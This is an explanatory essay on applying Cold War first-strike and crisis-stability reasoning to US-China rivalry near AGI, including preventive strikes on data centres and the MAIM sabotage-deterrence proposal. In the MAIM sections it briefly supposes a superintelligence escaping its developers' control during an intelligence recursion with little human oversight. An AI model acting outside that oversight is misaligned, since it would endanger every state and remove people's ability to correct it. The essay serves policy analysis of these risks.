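# First-strike and crisis-stability reasoning applied to rival states approaching AGI

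## How Cold War strategists reasoned about striking first

In nuclear strategy, first-strike stability means that neither side's forces give it a reason to attack first, even if it expects war. In the 1950s analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mostly for the US Air Force, realised that bombers able to destroy a country might themselves be easy to destroy on their runways, and that this vulnerability tempts both their owner and its opponent to attack early. Much of the arms-control debate in later decades was about which weapons increased or reduced that temptation. Some analysts of artificial intelligence now apply the same reasoning to rival states, chiefly the United States and China, one of which may come close to AI that would let it dominate the other. The nuclear reasoning rests on simple arithmetic and on assumptions about particular weapons, and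 both matter for the comparison.

### Bombers on their bases

In the summer of 1951 RAND began a study for the Air Staff, the headquarters of the Air Force, on how well American bombers would perform under atomic attack. General Vandenberg had the work sped up in 1952, and the team finished the first phase in 1953, according to RAND's follow-up report. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) sets out the detailed analysis. The team judged a base by its distance from the targets, from good entry points into Soviet defences, from the source of supplies, and from the places where an enemy could launch an attack on it. A base near the Soviet Union was close to its targets but also close to those launch points. When the team counted the bombers that the United States would probably lose on the ground, along with fuel and supply costs and losses to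 enemy fighters, they found that the force could be destroyed before it took off.

Albert Wohlstetter, the mathematician who led the study, later estimated in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that the Soviet Union could drop 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield on nearby bases as it could deliver at intercontinental range, and with far less warning. By then the Air Force had called many of its bombers home and kept the overseas bases mainly for refuelling. This helped against Soviet bombers but would help much less against long-range missiles. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had already warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that the defences planned for the 1950s would be useless against a missile that arrived with essentially no warning.

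### Why having the bomb was not enough

In the 1958 essay, Wohlstetter attacked the belief that two nuclear-armed states automatically deter each other. He found this belief almost everywhere, from Winston Churchill to the leaders of both American parties. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared two such states to scorpions in a bottle, but Wohlstetter thought the comparison left out the order of events. A first strike is meant to destroy an opponent's ability to hit back, or as much of it as possible, so a state can deter one only with the forces that would survive it. Strategists say a state has a secure second strike if it can absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return, which even a state with a large arsenal may be unable to do.

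One of Wohlstetter's examples came from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would arrive. Wohlstetter estimated that each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack on that scale, even if the ten were kept at separate sites in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater.

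He then listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear, one after another:

1. It must operate through years of peace at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms that start a war.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its commanders must make the decision to retaliate and get the order through.
4. It must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission.
5. It must get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
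6. It must destroy its targets in spite of shelters, dispersal and evacuation.

Failure at any one of these hurdles is enough to stop a weapon from retaliating. If every weapon had a four-in-five chance of clearing each of the last five, only about a third would do damage. Money spent on one hurdle is also unavailable for the others, and a design that does well at one may do badly at another. Wohlstetter expected the Polaris missile submarine to survive an attack better than most systems. But an enemy could jam its communications or destroy the centres that sent its orders, and its small missiles would do poorly against well-sheltered targets. By his figures, five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. Killing the same share would take about 60 weapons if the city had good shelters, and possibly more than a thousand if it had deep rock shelters.

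The defender also could not solve the problem by buying more bases. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a Soviet missile that could destroy it cost perhaps sixteen million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated that the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one.

Albert Wohlstetter's fears about the early 1960s proved too pessimistic, since the Soviet missile force grew more slowly than many Americans expected. But his distinction between owning weapons and being able to retaliate does not depend on that forecast, and later strategists kept it. They also kept his remark in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" that deterrence is a matter of comparative risks. At a bad moment, Soviet leaders might weigh a surprise attack against defeat in a smaller war, revolt among their allies, or an American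 attack they thought was coming, rather than against a safe peace.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling took up the last of these possibilities in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980). In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. The burglar would like to leave, and the householder would like him to. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot. The householder knows this, and the burglar knows that he knows. Either could kill the other in self-defence, although neither wanted a fight.

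A short calculation shows when such a fear is strong enough to act on. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who later worked at RAND, explained the comparison behind it in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). American planners usually compared starting a nuclear war with staying at peace, and concluded that deterrence held because war was always worse. Kent thought that a leader in a crisis would instead compare striking first with waiting, and that the expected harm from waiting was the harm from being struck multiplied by the chance of being struck.

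Let L1 be the cost to a state of a war in which it strikes first, L2 the cost of a war in which the other side does, and let peace cost nothing. If the state puts the chance of being attacked at p, waiting costs it p × L2 on average. Striking first costs L1. The state therefore does better to strike when p × L2 is greater than L1, that is, when

p > L1 / L2.

Suppose that a government would lose 100 if it were struck first (L2) but only 60 if it struck first (L1), because its strike would destroy much of the opponent's force and weaken the retaliation. The threshold is then 60/100, or 0.6, so a government that thinks the probability of an attack is higher than that has reason to attack. Now suppose that both sides put their weapons where an attack cannot reach them. Striking first then does little to reduce a government's losses, and L1 rises to 95. The threshold rises to 0.95, so a government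 would have to be nearly certain of an attack before it gained anything by going first. The crisis is safer because war has become worse for the attacker, though it is hardly any different for the victim.

Mutual fear can raise p. Suppose one government sees a 0.3 chance that its opponent wants war for reasons of its own, well below the threshold of 0.6. It also sees an even chance that an opponent that doesn't want war is afraid enough to strike anyway. The combined probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65, which gives the government reason to strike even though neither fear alone would have. If both sides have survivable forces, the threshold rises to 0.95, and 0.65 falls far below it. The opponent can make the same calculation, so it has less reason to be afraid.

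Schelling started from a chain of probabilities of this kind but objected that it left the source of the second fear, and the third, unexplained. He therefore built a game in which peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised minus 0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it should not, through madness or error, and both know that chance. When it is 0.2 on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. When it is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack and end with nothing. The change comes at 0.5 (the figure differs from L1/L2 because in this game both sides can attack at once). If only one side's chance passes that threshold, both still attack, because the other must attack in self-defence and the first knows it.

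Schelling found that the danger of war either stayed at the level of the original risks or jumped to certainty, with no spiral in between. The same is true of the example above. If both governments know that the original risk is 0.3, both know that it is too small to make either strike, so neither has a reason for the second fear.

Thomas Schelling had to add something to calm calculation to explain how fear could grow by degrees. One candidate was nervousness. A burglar who sees a householder's hand shake becomes jumpier himself, which makes the householder more nervous in turn. Another candidate, which works even for people with steady nerves, was a warning system that makes mistakes. Radar operators can miss an attack by taking a bomber for a seagull, or raise a false alarm by taking a seagull for a bomber. A government that grows more afraid of surprise will tell them to react to weaker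 evidence, so they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Its opponent then faces a higher risk of being attacked by accident and adjusts its own system in the same way.

The outcome depends heavily on how strong that reaction is. Suppose each side starts with a 0.1 chance of attacking in error and adds to it half the risk it sees on the other side. Each side's risk climbs to 0.15, then 0.175, and settles at 0.2. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's risk, the risk climbs to 0.19, 0.27 and 0.34, passes the 0.6 threshold on the eighth round and keeps rising. Survivable weapons also weaken the reaction, because a government that can wait until it is sure has less need to act on weaker evidence of an attack.

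Both sides would be safer if they agreed to react more slowly. Schelling saw that they would have trouble keeping this agreement, because neither can inspect the instructions the other has given its radar crews. He suggested that the richer side might do better to pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

### Attacking early and attacking before it is too late

The burglar's shot would be a preemptive attack, which a state makes because it believes its opponent is about to strike. A state makes a preventive attack when no attack seems imminent but it expects its opponent to be stronger later and prefers to fight now. American officials considered preventive attacks more than once during the Cold War. The L1/L2 condition was designed for the preemptive case. A government considering preventive war may strike even if it sees no chance of being attacked this month, because it weighs L1 against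 a future in which it has to give way or fight from weakness. Reassuring it about the opponent's present intentions therefore does little to deter it.

A use-or-lose incentive is pressure to use a weapon or an advantage now because it may be destroyed or lose its value later. Missiles in the open create this pressure over hours, while a technological lead that a rival is closing creates it over months or years.

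The most dangerous case in theory is a "splendid first strike", the strategists' term for an attack so complete that no meaningful retaliation follows. L1 then falls towards zero, which pulls the threshold towards zero too, so even a slight suspicion of the other side becomes a reason to attack.

### Which weapons calm a crisis

If L1 is what holds governments back, then a weapon's effect on a crisis depends on what it can hit and whether it can survive. Schelling's conclusions ran against common intuitions about disarmament. A missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their shelters should worry even its owner, because it works best before the enemy has fired, and the enemy knows that. If the missile is also exposed, its owner must fire first or lose the chance to use it. Schelling wrote that such weapons amount to a tacit declaration that one expects to strike first, which gives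 the other side a reason to strike a little earlier. An inaccurate missile that can destroy only cities, and that nobody can find, gives its owner no reason to hurry, and Schelling called weapons of this type profoundly defensive.

The missile submarine came closest to the ideal. It could stay hidden at sea and fire back days later, so it had nothing to gain from going first. Schelling said that Americans should not even wish to be the only ones with invulnerable submarines, since a Soviet Union that feared for its own weapons would be quicker to use them. The US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, if only to learn how to hide its own, but he hoped it would fail. Whether AI could now find them is disputed. Wohlstetter's third hurdle still applies, because a submarine that survives an attack can't deter anyone if it never receives its orders.

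Schelling also argued that larger forces on both sides can make a disarming attack harder, and that a treaty that cuts both arsenals evenly may make one easier. In his example, each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile, and a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively. If the state has 200 missiles, an attacker needs a little over 200 to bring it below 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Schelling warned that this model was too simple to justify an arms race. Among other things, it assumes that each missile carries one warhead.

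### Measuring the incentive

Thirty years later Kent tried to quantify this reasoning. He distinguished crisis stability from first-strike stability, which people often confused. Crisis stability is the wider condition in which a crisis does not push either side into attacking. Fear, bad information and misjudgement can upset it, as can the forces themselves. First-strike stability concerns only the forces: how many weapons each side has, of what type, and how exposed they are. Kent thought he could measure first-strike stability, though he did not believe anyone could measure crisis stability, and he published his method in *First-Strike Stability* (Kent and Thaler, 1989).

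The method begins with a simulated attack. The side that strikes first fires at the most rewarding targets, such as submarines in port and bombers on the ground, and then at missiles in hardened silos, as long as each shot reduces the retaliation enough. Each side then fires its remaining weapons at the other's "value". For the Soviet Union, Kent defined this as population, war industry, the national leadership and forces able to invade neighbours. Each extra weapon adds less damage than the last. By the study's estimate, 2,000 weapons would destroy about 80 per cent of American value but only about 55 per cent of Soviet value, because Soviet value was less concentrated.

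For side A, the cost of the war is then

C = D(A) + 0.3 × (1 − D(B)),

where D(A) and D(B) are the shares of value that each side loses. The second term counts damage that A failed to inflict on B, at a discount, since leaders care more about their own country. If both sides lose 70 per cent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The analyst works out this cost four times, for each side going first and for each side going second, and combines the four results in a single index. When going second costs both sides much more than going first, the forces themselves are a reason for war. Within one side, the two costs are the L1 and L2 of the earlier condition.

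Kent chose 0.3 himself and said that the method would work with any other preference. The method was mainly useful for comparing one set of forces with another. An earlier version of the work, *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), concluded that American and Soviet forces of the time gave neither side an undue incentive to strike first. It added that cutting numbers alone would do little for stability and might harm it, because the type of weapon and its basing mattered more. This agrees with what Schelling had worked out in his example of 200 missiles and a coin toss.

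These terms have never been defined quite as neatly outside RAND. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reports that the American arms negotiator Edward Warner used "crisis stability" more narrowly, to mean only the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first. It also observes that supporters of "strategic stability" have never agreed on one definition.

Some strategists rejected the substance of the theory as well as its vocabulary. Builder (1978), writing at RAND, argued in *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities* that the United States should seek weapons able to destroy Soviet forces and be ready to use them first. He thought they would do more to deter a conflict than to start one. The United States never fully chose between the two views. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, points out that both Schelling and American governments wanted stability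 but also wanted to coerce opponents with nuclear threats, and that these aims often conflicted. This is a serious objection to treating the theory as a record of what states did, because a government that wants to frighten its rival can use some of the instability that, according to the theory, it should remove.

### The terms of the AI debate

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of important tasks, though authors set the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed ones. Judged by Wohlstetter's six hurdles, such a lead would be very hard to gain, because the leading state would need a way to stop nearly every weapon its opponents could launch in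 retaliation, or to make their leaders unwilling to launch them.

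## The case that a rival close to AGI invites attack

Some analysts think that a state close to AGI would, much like the American bombers of 1951, be powerful enough to frighten a rival and exposed enough to tempt it to attack. They start from the premise that AI might stop an opponent from retaliating, or that the opponent might at least believe so. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) adopt two assumptions from Americans who want to race for superintelligence: that its first owner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that China and Russia, if they hold the same beliefs, will see an American project as a threat to their existence and will have reason to stop it by force.

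Rivals of the United States could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or perhaps a few tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and hope that an American government equally afraid of nuclear war would limit its response. They would not have to start an all-out nuclear war, which would be as bad for them as letting the United States finish building AGI. The attack would have to come before the AI was ready. The usual term for such an attack is preventive, though Katzke and Futerman call it preemptive.

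In their view, the United States could avoid a serious risk of such a war in only three ways. Its rivals might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might hide its progress, which would be hard for a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips and researchers. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning the race, which would have to be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. A rival that can steal the work can keep up without attacking, so the United States might make an attack more likely by securing its laboratories better.

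### What stands in for the bomber base

Whether the Cold War reasoning fits depends on what is vulnerable, which is often a nuclear force. AI might one day locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. The state that owned the threatened weapons, normally the one behind in AI, would then feel pressure to use them before they became worthless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that a state losing ground might also be tempted to let machines make launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

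The AI programme can itself be vulnerable to attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that a government that gathers its researchers and computers in one place to keep out spies makes them easier to destroy in a single attack. Here the leading state is the one with something to lose. It can't launch a half-trained model as it could a bomber, but it can speed up the work, deploy the model early, or attack the forces that threaten it. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed system of deterrence by sabotage, hope this vulnerability will restrain both sides.

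A third version treats deploying the AI as the first strike. If the other side expects to lose once the AI is running, it will react to an order to deploy as it would to an order to launch. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Its designers thought that states outside the leader's alliance could see deployment as a threat to their existence if no treaty protected their autonomy. In Tan's game-theory model of the race, deployment is also a form of preemption.

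| Version of the comparison | Source of the danger | Who is under use-or-lose pressure | What that state might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nuclear force is the bomber base | A rival's AI may find or intercept the weapons | The state behind in AI | Put its weapons on quicker alert, automate their launch, or attack while it can still deter |
| The AI programme is the bomber base | A rival may sabotage or bomb it | The state ahead in AI | Hurry the programme, use the AI early, or attack the rival's forces |
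| Deployment is the first strike | The AI may overpower other states once it is in use | The state behind, and also the leader if it expects an attack | The state behind attacks before deployment, and the leader deploys sooner |

The nuclear version fits the 1950s less well than it seems to. A state with exposed bombers could then reduce its losses by striking first and destroying the enemy's bombers. A state that is behind in AI cannot reduce its losses this way if the leader's nuclear weapons are safe from attack. In the earlier notation, its L1 stays close to its L2, and the threshold for striking stays high. But it could lose its ability to deter, which gives it a reason to do something smaller while its deterrent still protects it, such as attacking the leader's data centres. Katzke and Futerman describe this kind of limited attack, and explaining it requires the theory of preventive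 war.

### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one, even when each knows how strong the other is. One of his answers was that a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future power. It may sincerely promise to leave a weaker neighbour alone, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and no higher authority will hold it to the promise. The neighbour expects this and may prefer to fight before the balance shifts. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), found the same mechanism behind several apparently separate causes of war, and traced it to large, rapid shifts in power.

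Suppose that two states divide something worth 1 in each period. The declining state could win a share p by force today, at a cost c, and the war would settle the division for good. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer in this period is the whole stake, worth 1. From the next period on, the declining state can expect only q, the smaller share that its reduced strength will bring it. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one. It does better to attack now when

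p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + dq/(1 − d).

The left side is the value of fighting, and the right side is the highest possible value of peace. Dividing a share by 1 − d gives its total value over all future periods, with later periods counting for less.

If d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, fighting is worth 5 − c. If the declining state expects to keep a share of 0.3, peace is worth 1 + 2.7 = 3.7, so war makes sense only if c is below 1.3. If it expects to keep 0.05, peace is worth 1.45 and the limit on c rises to 3.55. A government that expects to lose nearly everything will therefore accept wartime losses almost three times as large as one that expects a moderate decline. Even if the state expects to keep nothing (q = 0), the limit is only 4, and it will not attack if it expects greater wartime losses than that.

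An attack may also fail to stop the shift. Suppose it works half the time and, when it fails, the attacker gets 0.05 in every period, starting now. The attacker's average share from fighting is then 0.275, so fighting is worth 2.75 − c. The limit on c falls from 3.55 to 1.3. In this example, an unreliable attack against a catastrophic shift is no more attractive than a reliable attack against a moderate one.

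Secret sabotage is different, because a failed attempt may leave the attacker no worse off than if it had waited. The limit on c is then 3.55 times the chance of success, or about 0.36 for a one-in-ten chance. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, makes the general point in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes that if an attack costs almost nothing, a state has little reason to hold back even when the chance of success is tiny, and that some ways of attacking AI would cost very little.

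The cost must include the risk of escalation. Suppose a limited strike costs 0.2 and a nuclear war would cost 20, twice the value of owning the whole stake for ever. A state that expects q to fall to 0.05, and is sure its strike will work, could accept up to about a 17 per cent chance of nuclear war. If the strike works only half the time, with the same loss when it fails, the highest acceptable chance drops to 5.5 per cent. All these numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the hope that both sides could keep the fighting limited, which is central to Katzke and Futerman's case.

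In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the possibility that adversaries of the United States may fear such dominance even if powerful AI never provides it. They suggest that the United States could reduce the danger of preventive attack by demonstrating that it would not use AI to threaten other nations' survival. In the model, this would raise the q that its rivals expect. A promise alone would do little, because q depends on what the United States could do later. The United States would have to give up some of that power or ensure that breaking the promise would harm its own interests.

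Sharing the technology might work better. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the premise that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. It adds that the size of the gap in AI capability matters more than who first crosses a threshold, so China would have much less to fear if its AI stayed almost as good. The obvious objection is that a government that wants a decisive advantage won't want to share the technology. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself could help governments make binding commitments. That would address the underlying problem, but a frightened rival would need such a commitment before the shift in power, when the technology might not yet be available.

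### What leaders would have to believe

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) used a similar theory in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to judge how likely such an attack is. They developed a framework of variables, applied it to three scenarios, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables from the later version of the study in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*). Each has a counterpart in the inequality above.

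1. **The expected shift in the balance of power.** This sets q. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. If AI systems rapidly improve themselves and the first state keeps its lead, the state behind may face a permanent loss.
2. **The effectiveness of preventive strategies.** This is the chance that an attack stops the shift. It is higher if AGI depends on a few huge data centres. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing and hardening them and building spare ones.
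3. **The costs of those strategies.** They make up c, which for China and the United States includes the risk of nuclear war.
4. **How inevitable conflict with the rival seems.** A state may accept that a rival will become stronger if it doesn't expect the rival to attack it or make extreme demands. In the model, it then expects to keep more than it could win by force.

Most leaders will not hold all the beliefs that together favour attack. They would have to think that AGI was about to shift power decisively and irreversibly towards an enemy bent on their destruction, and that force could prevent this without setting off a general war that might destroy them anyway. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders who did believe all this "might roll the iron dice". The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also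 expect change to be fast and the first state to keep its lead.

A RAND exercise gives some support to this emphasis on belief. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants disagreed about how much time the US government had to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought the first state to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This pattern fits the framework's prediction, although people in an exercise do not face the consequences of war. Clark sees an awkward choice for anyone who advises governments, because it seems irresponsible to keep leaders ignorant of what powerful AI could do, but leaders who become convinced of its power are more likely to consider attacking.

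Burdette and Demelash also found that war was more likely to come from an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from an attempt to prevent one. The retitled version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this finding but applies it to "preventive attacks", which need not grow into wars. Their variables suggest why the monopolist might be more dangerous. A state that already has AGI knows the technology works and may be able to use it to make an attack more effective and less costly, while a state that is behind has to act on a forecast, with weaker tools.

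A rival close to AGI could thus be in most danger from a state that already has it. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post, considers a leading power that sees a challenger about to get AGI first. It compares that power's dilemma with the one the United States faced as the Soviet Union developed nuclear weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were among those who favoured attacking the Soviet Union then, but American leaders thought the losses would be too great.

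In September 2026, WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) reported that an American expert had proposed targeted US military strikes on data centres to prevent a Chinese breakthrough to superintelligence. Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed the proposal to a former Obama administration official. A Chinese planner might well take note of the proposal, though it is not evidence of government policy.

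### Wonder weapons and short deadlines

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might give the first state to develop it an advantage by suddenly producing a "decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He and his colleague Joel Predd had listed such weapons among the security problems that AGI might bring, along with a broader shift in the global balance of power. These problems would put different pressures on a rival, because a wonder weapon could cut q almost to nothing from one month to the next, while economic growth would reduce it over years and leave more time to respond.

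Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks that time will be short. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he warns that a state might start a war to prevent a rival from getting AI that the attacker saw as an intolerable future threat. (Like Katzke and Futerman, he calls this preemptive.) The AI might be able to neutralise the attacker's nuclear deterrent, carry out unstoppable cyberattacks, or produce much faster economic growth. Brundage writes that a government that believed a rival was close to such a capability could feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even if its information was incomplete.

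He thinks the danger is greater than in the Cold War because AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, as it regularly does for competing companies. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction, and they invested heavily in diplomacy and in contacts between their armed forces. With AI, governments might see a point of no return approaching before they had agreed on any rules for dealing with it.

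Brundage may underestimate how long AGI would take to get from laboratories to armies. Mueller expects it to need more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces. He also doubts that China would want to attack. Its leaders might let the Americans get to AGI first, steal the results, and count on using them more effectively. Bombing American data centres would then destroy research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

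Rapid progress can also both strengthen and weaken the case for attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would have to come from a very rapid leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. But if the leap is fast enough, a rival may learn of it only when an attack is already useless. Preventive war therefore needs a shift too fast for the rival to match but slow enough for it to see and stop, unless the rival attacks on the basis of a forecast. This narrows the case considerably, but it also gives a government that takes the forecasts seriously reason to act long before it has proof.

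### Fear without a real threat

Fearon himself does not think AGI would let a state avoid nuclear retaliation, and argues in the RAND collection that states with well-prepared nuclear forces would remain very hard to coerce. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

In Schelling's game, fear did not feed on itself when both sides knew that the original risk of attack was small. AI makes this harder to know. Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot be counted like missiles and that current measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. A secret cyberattack might even disable a state's weapons without its knowledge. Such uncertainty could cause alarm even if neither side has a working wonder weapon. Suppose American officials know that their AI cannot find Chinese submarines, but Chinese officials do not know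 this. China puts its forces on higher alert, and American officials, who see no reason for alarm, wonder whether China is preparing to attack.

If both sides' nuclear forces would actually survive a first strike, launching one deliberately would still be ruinous. Unfounded fear is therefore more likely to cause harm by leading states to put their forces on alert sooner and loosen their rules for launching, which makes accidental war more likely. An attack on data centres is easier to imagine, because its planners could tell themselves that it would not lead to nuclear war.

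Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that governments would go that far. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and suggest that a government might do the same to stop a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could help turn a crisis there into a war, even if neither side had planned to attack the other's AI programme.

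They think preventive war would be especially likely if a rival had visibly begun an intelligence explosion, in which its AI systems build ever more capable successors. Politicians who had dismissed superintelligence as science fiction would then have to decide quickly whether to attack.

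## The case that threats of mutual sabotage can prevent a race to superintelligence

A government that wants to dominate other states through advanced AI might decide not to try if it expects them to sabotage its project. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

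Threats against data centres predate MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. David Abecassis mentions this proposal in MIRI's critique, *Refining MAIM* (2025). The simplest form of MAIM, by contrast, needs no treaty, because it relies on what frightened governments might do anyway.

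### Why rivals would interfere

Suppose one state begins an all-out effort to build superintelligence. If it succeeds and keeps control of the AI, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it loses control, the AI may threaten everybody, including the state's allies. Both outcomes endanger its rivals' survival, so a rival government can decide to interfere without knowing which is more likely. Even a believable promise to use the AI peacefully would not reduce the risk of losing control of it.

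Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the most plausible route to dominance is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with little human involvement and each generation builds the next. The United States and China may be only months apart, but a recursion could turn a small lead into an unbeatable one. People would also have the least oversight of what their systems were building during this stage. Most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, so Hendrycks and Khoja think that governments cannot base their security on the hope that it will not succeed.

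In a speech reported by Fortune (2025), Schmidt concluded that a country only six months behind would have to consider bombing the leader's data centres if it could otherwise never catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think states can interfere with rivals' AI projects. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. How much damage an attacker could do is disputed.

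### The ladder and the measures meant to steady it

The threatened response has several levels, which strategists call an escalation ladder. A government might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally threaten wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting at the lowest level gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the government find out whether its weaker methods are enough.

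Hendrycks and his co-authors want each side to link its threats to specific activities before a crisis, above all to an intelligence recursion, and to keep discussing where its redlines lie. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line drawn at "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone, but they deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still seem reluctant to test the threshold.

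Another proposal is mutual inspection, so that governments do not have to rely on spies alone. States might, for example, verify the location of chips or use AI to help inspect data centres. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a government is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but may need those inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line that triggers sabotage. To avoid this, it would have to threaten harmless AI projects or targets outside AI, and he expects states to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can start with each country's own intelligence and add verification later. That depends on how much spies can see, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they would see less than MAIM requires.

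The proposal most at odds with ordinary security advice is to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as an escalation. In a review of the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Oscar Delaney lists steps that a supporter of MAIM might favour. The United States could build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity. With less secure systems, rivals could see more of its work and would have less need for missiles if they wanted to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which supports MAIM as an alternative to racing, warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

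This restraint is hard to reconcile with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A laboratory that remains vulnerable to Chinese intelligence agencies may also be vulnerable to less cautious thieves.

### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return, but the two arrangements work quite differently.

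| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | An AI project that rivals see as a threat to their survival |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Main purpose of the response | To punish the attacker | To deny the racing state its prize |
| What must be safe or exposed | Retaliatory forces must be safe, and cities exposed | AI projects must be exposed |
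| Intended duration | Indefinite | Some years, until states can verify restraint |

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and call it preemption. By Cold War definitions, MAIM is closer to prevention, because no attack is imminent when a rival's AI systems start doing research. It would be preemption only if finishing a superintelligence were itself a kind of attack, which is roughly what they believe.

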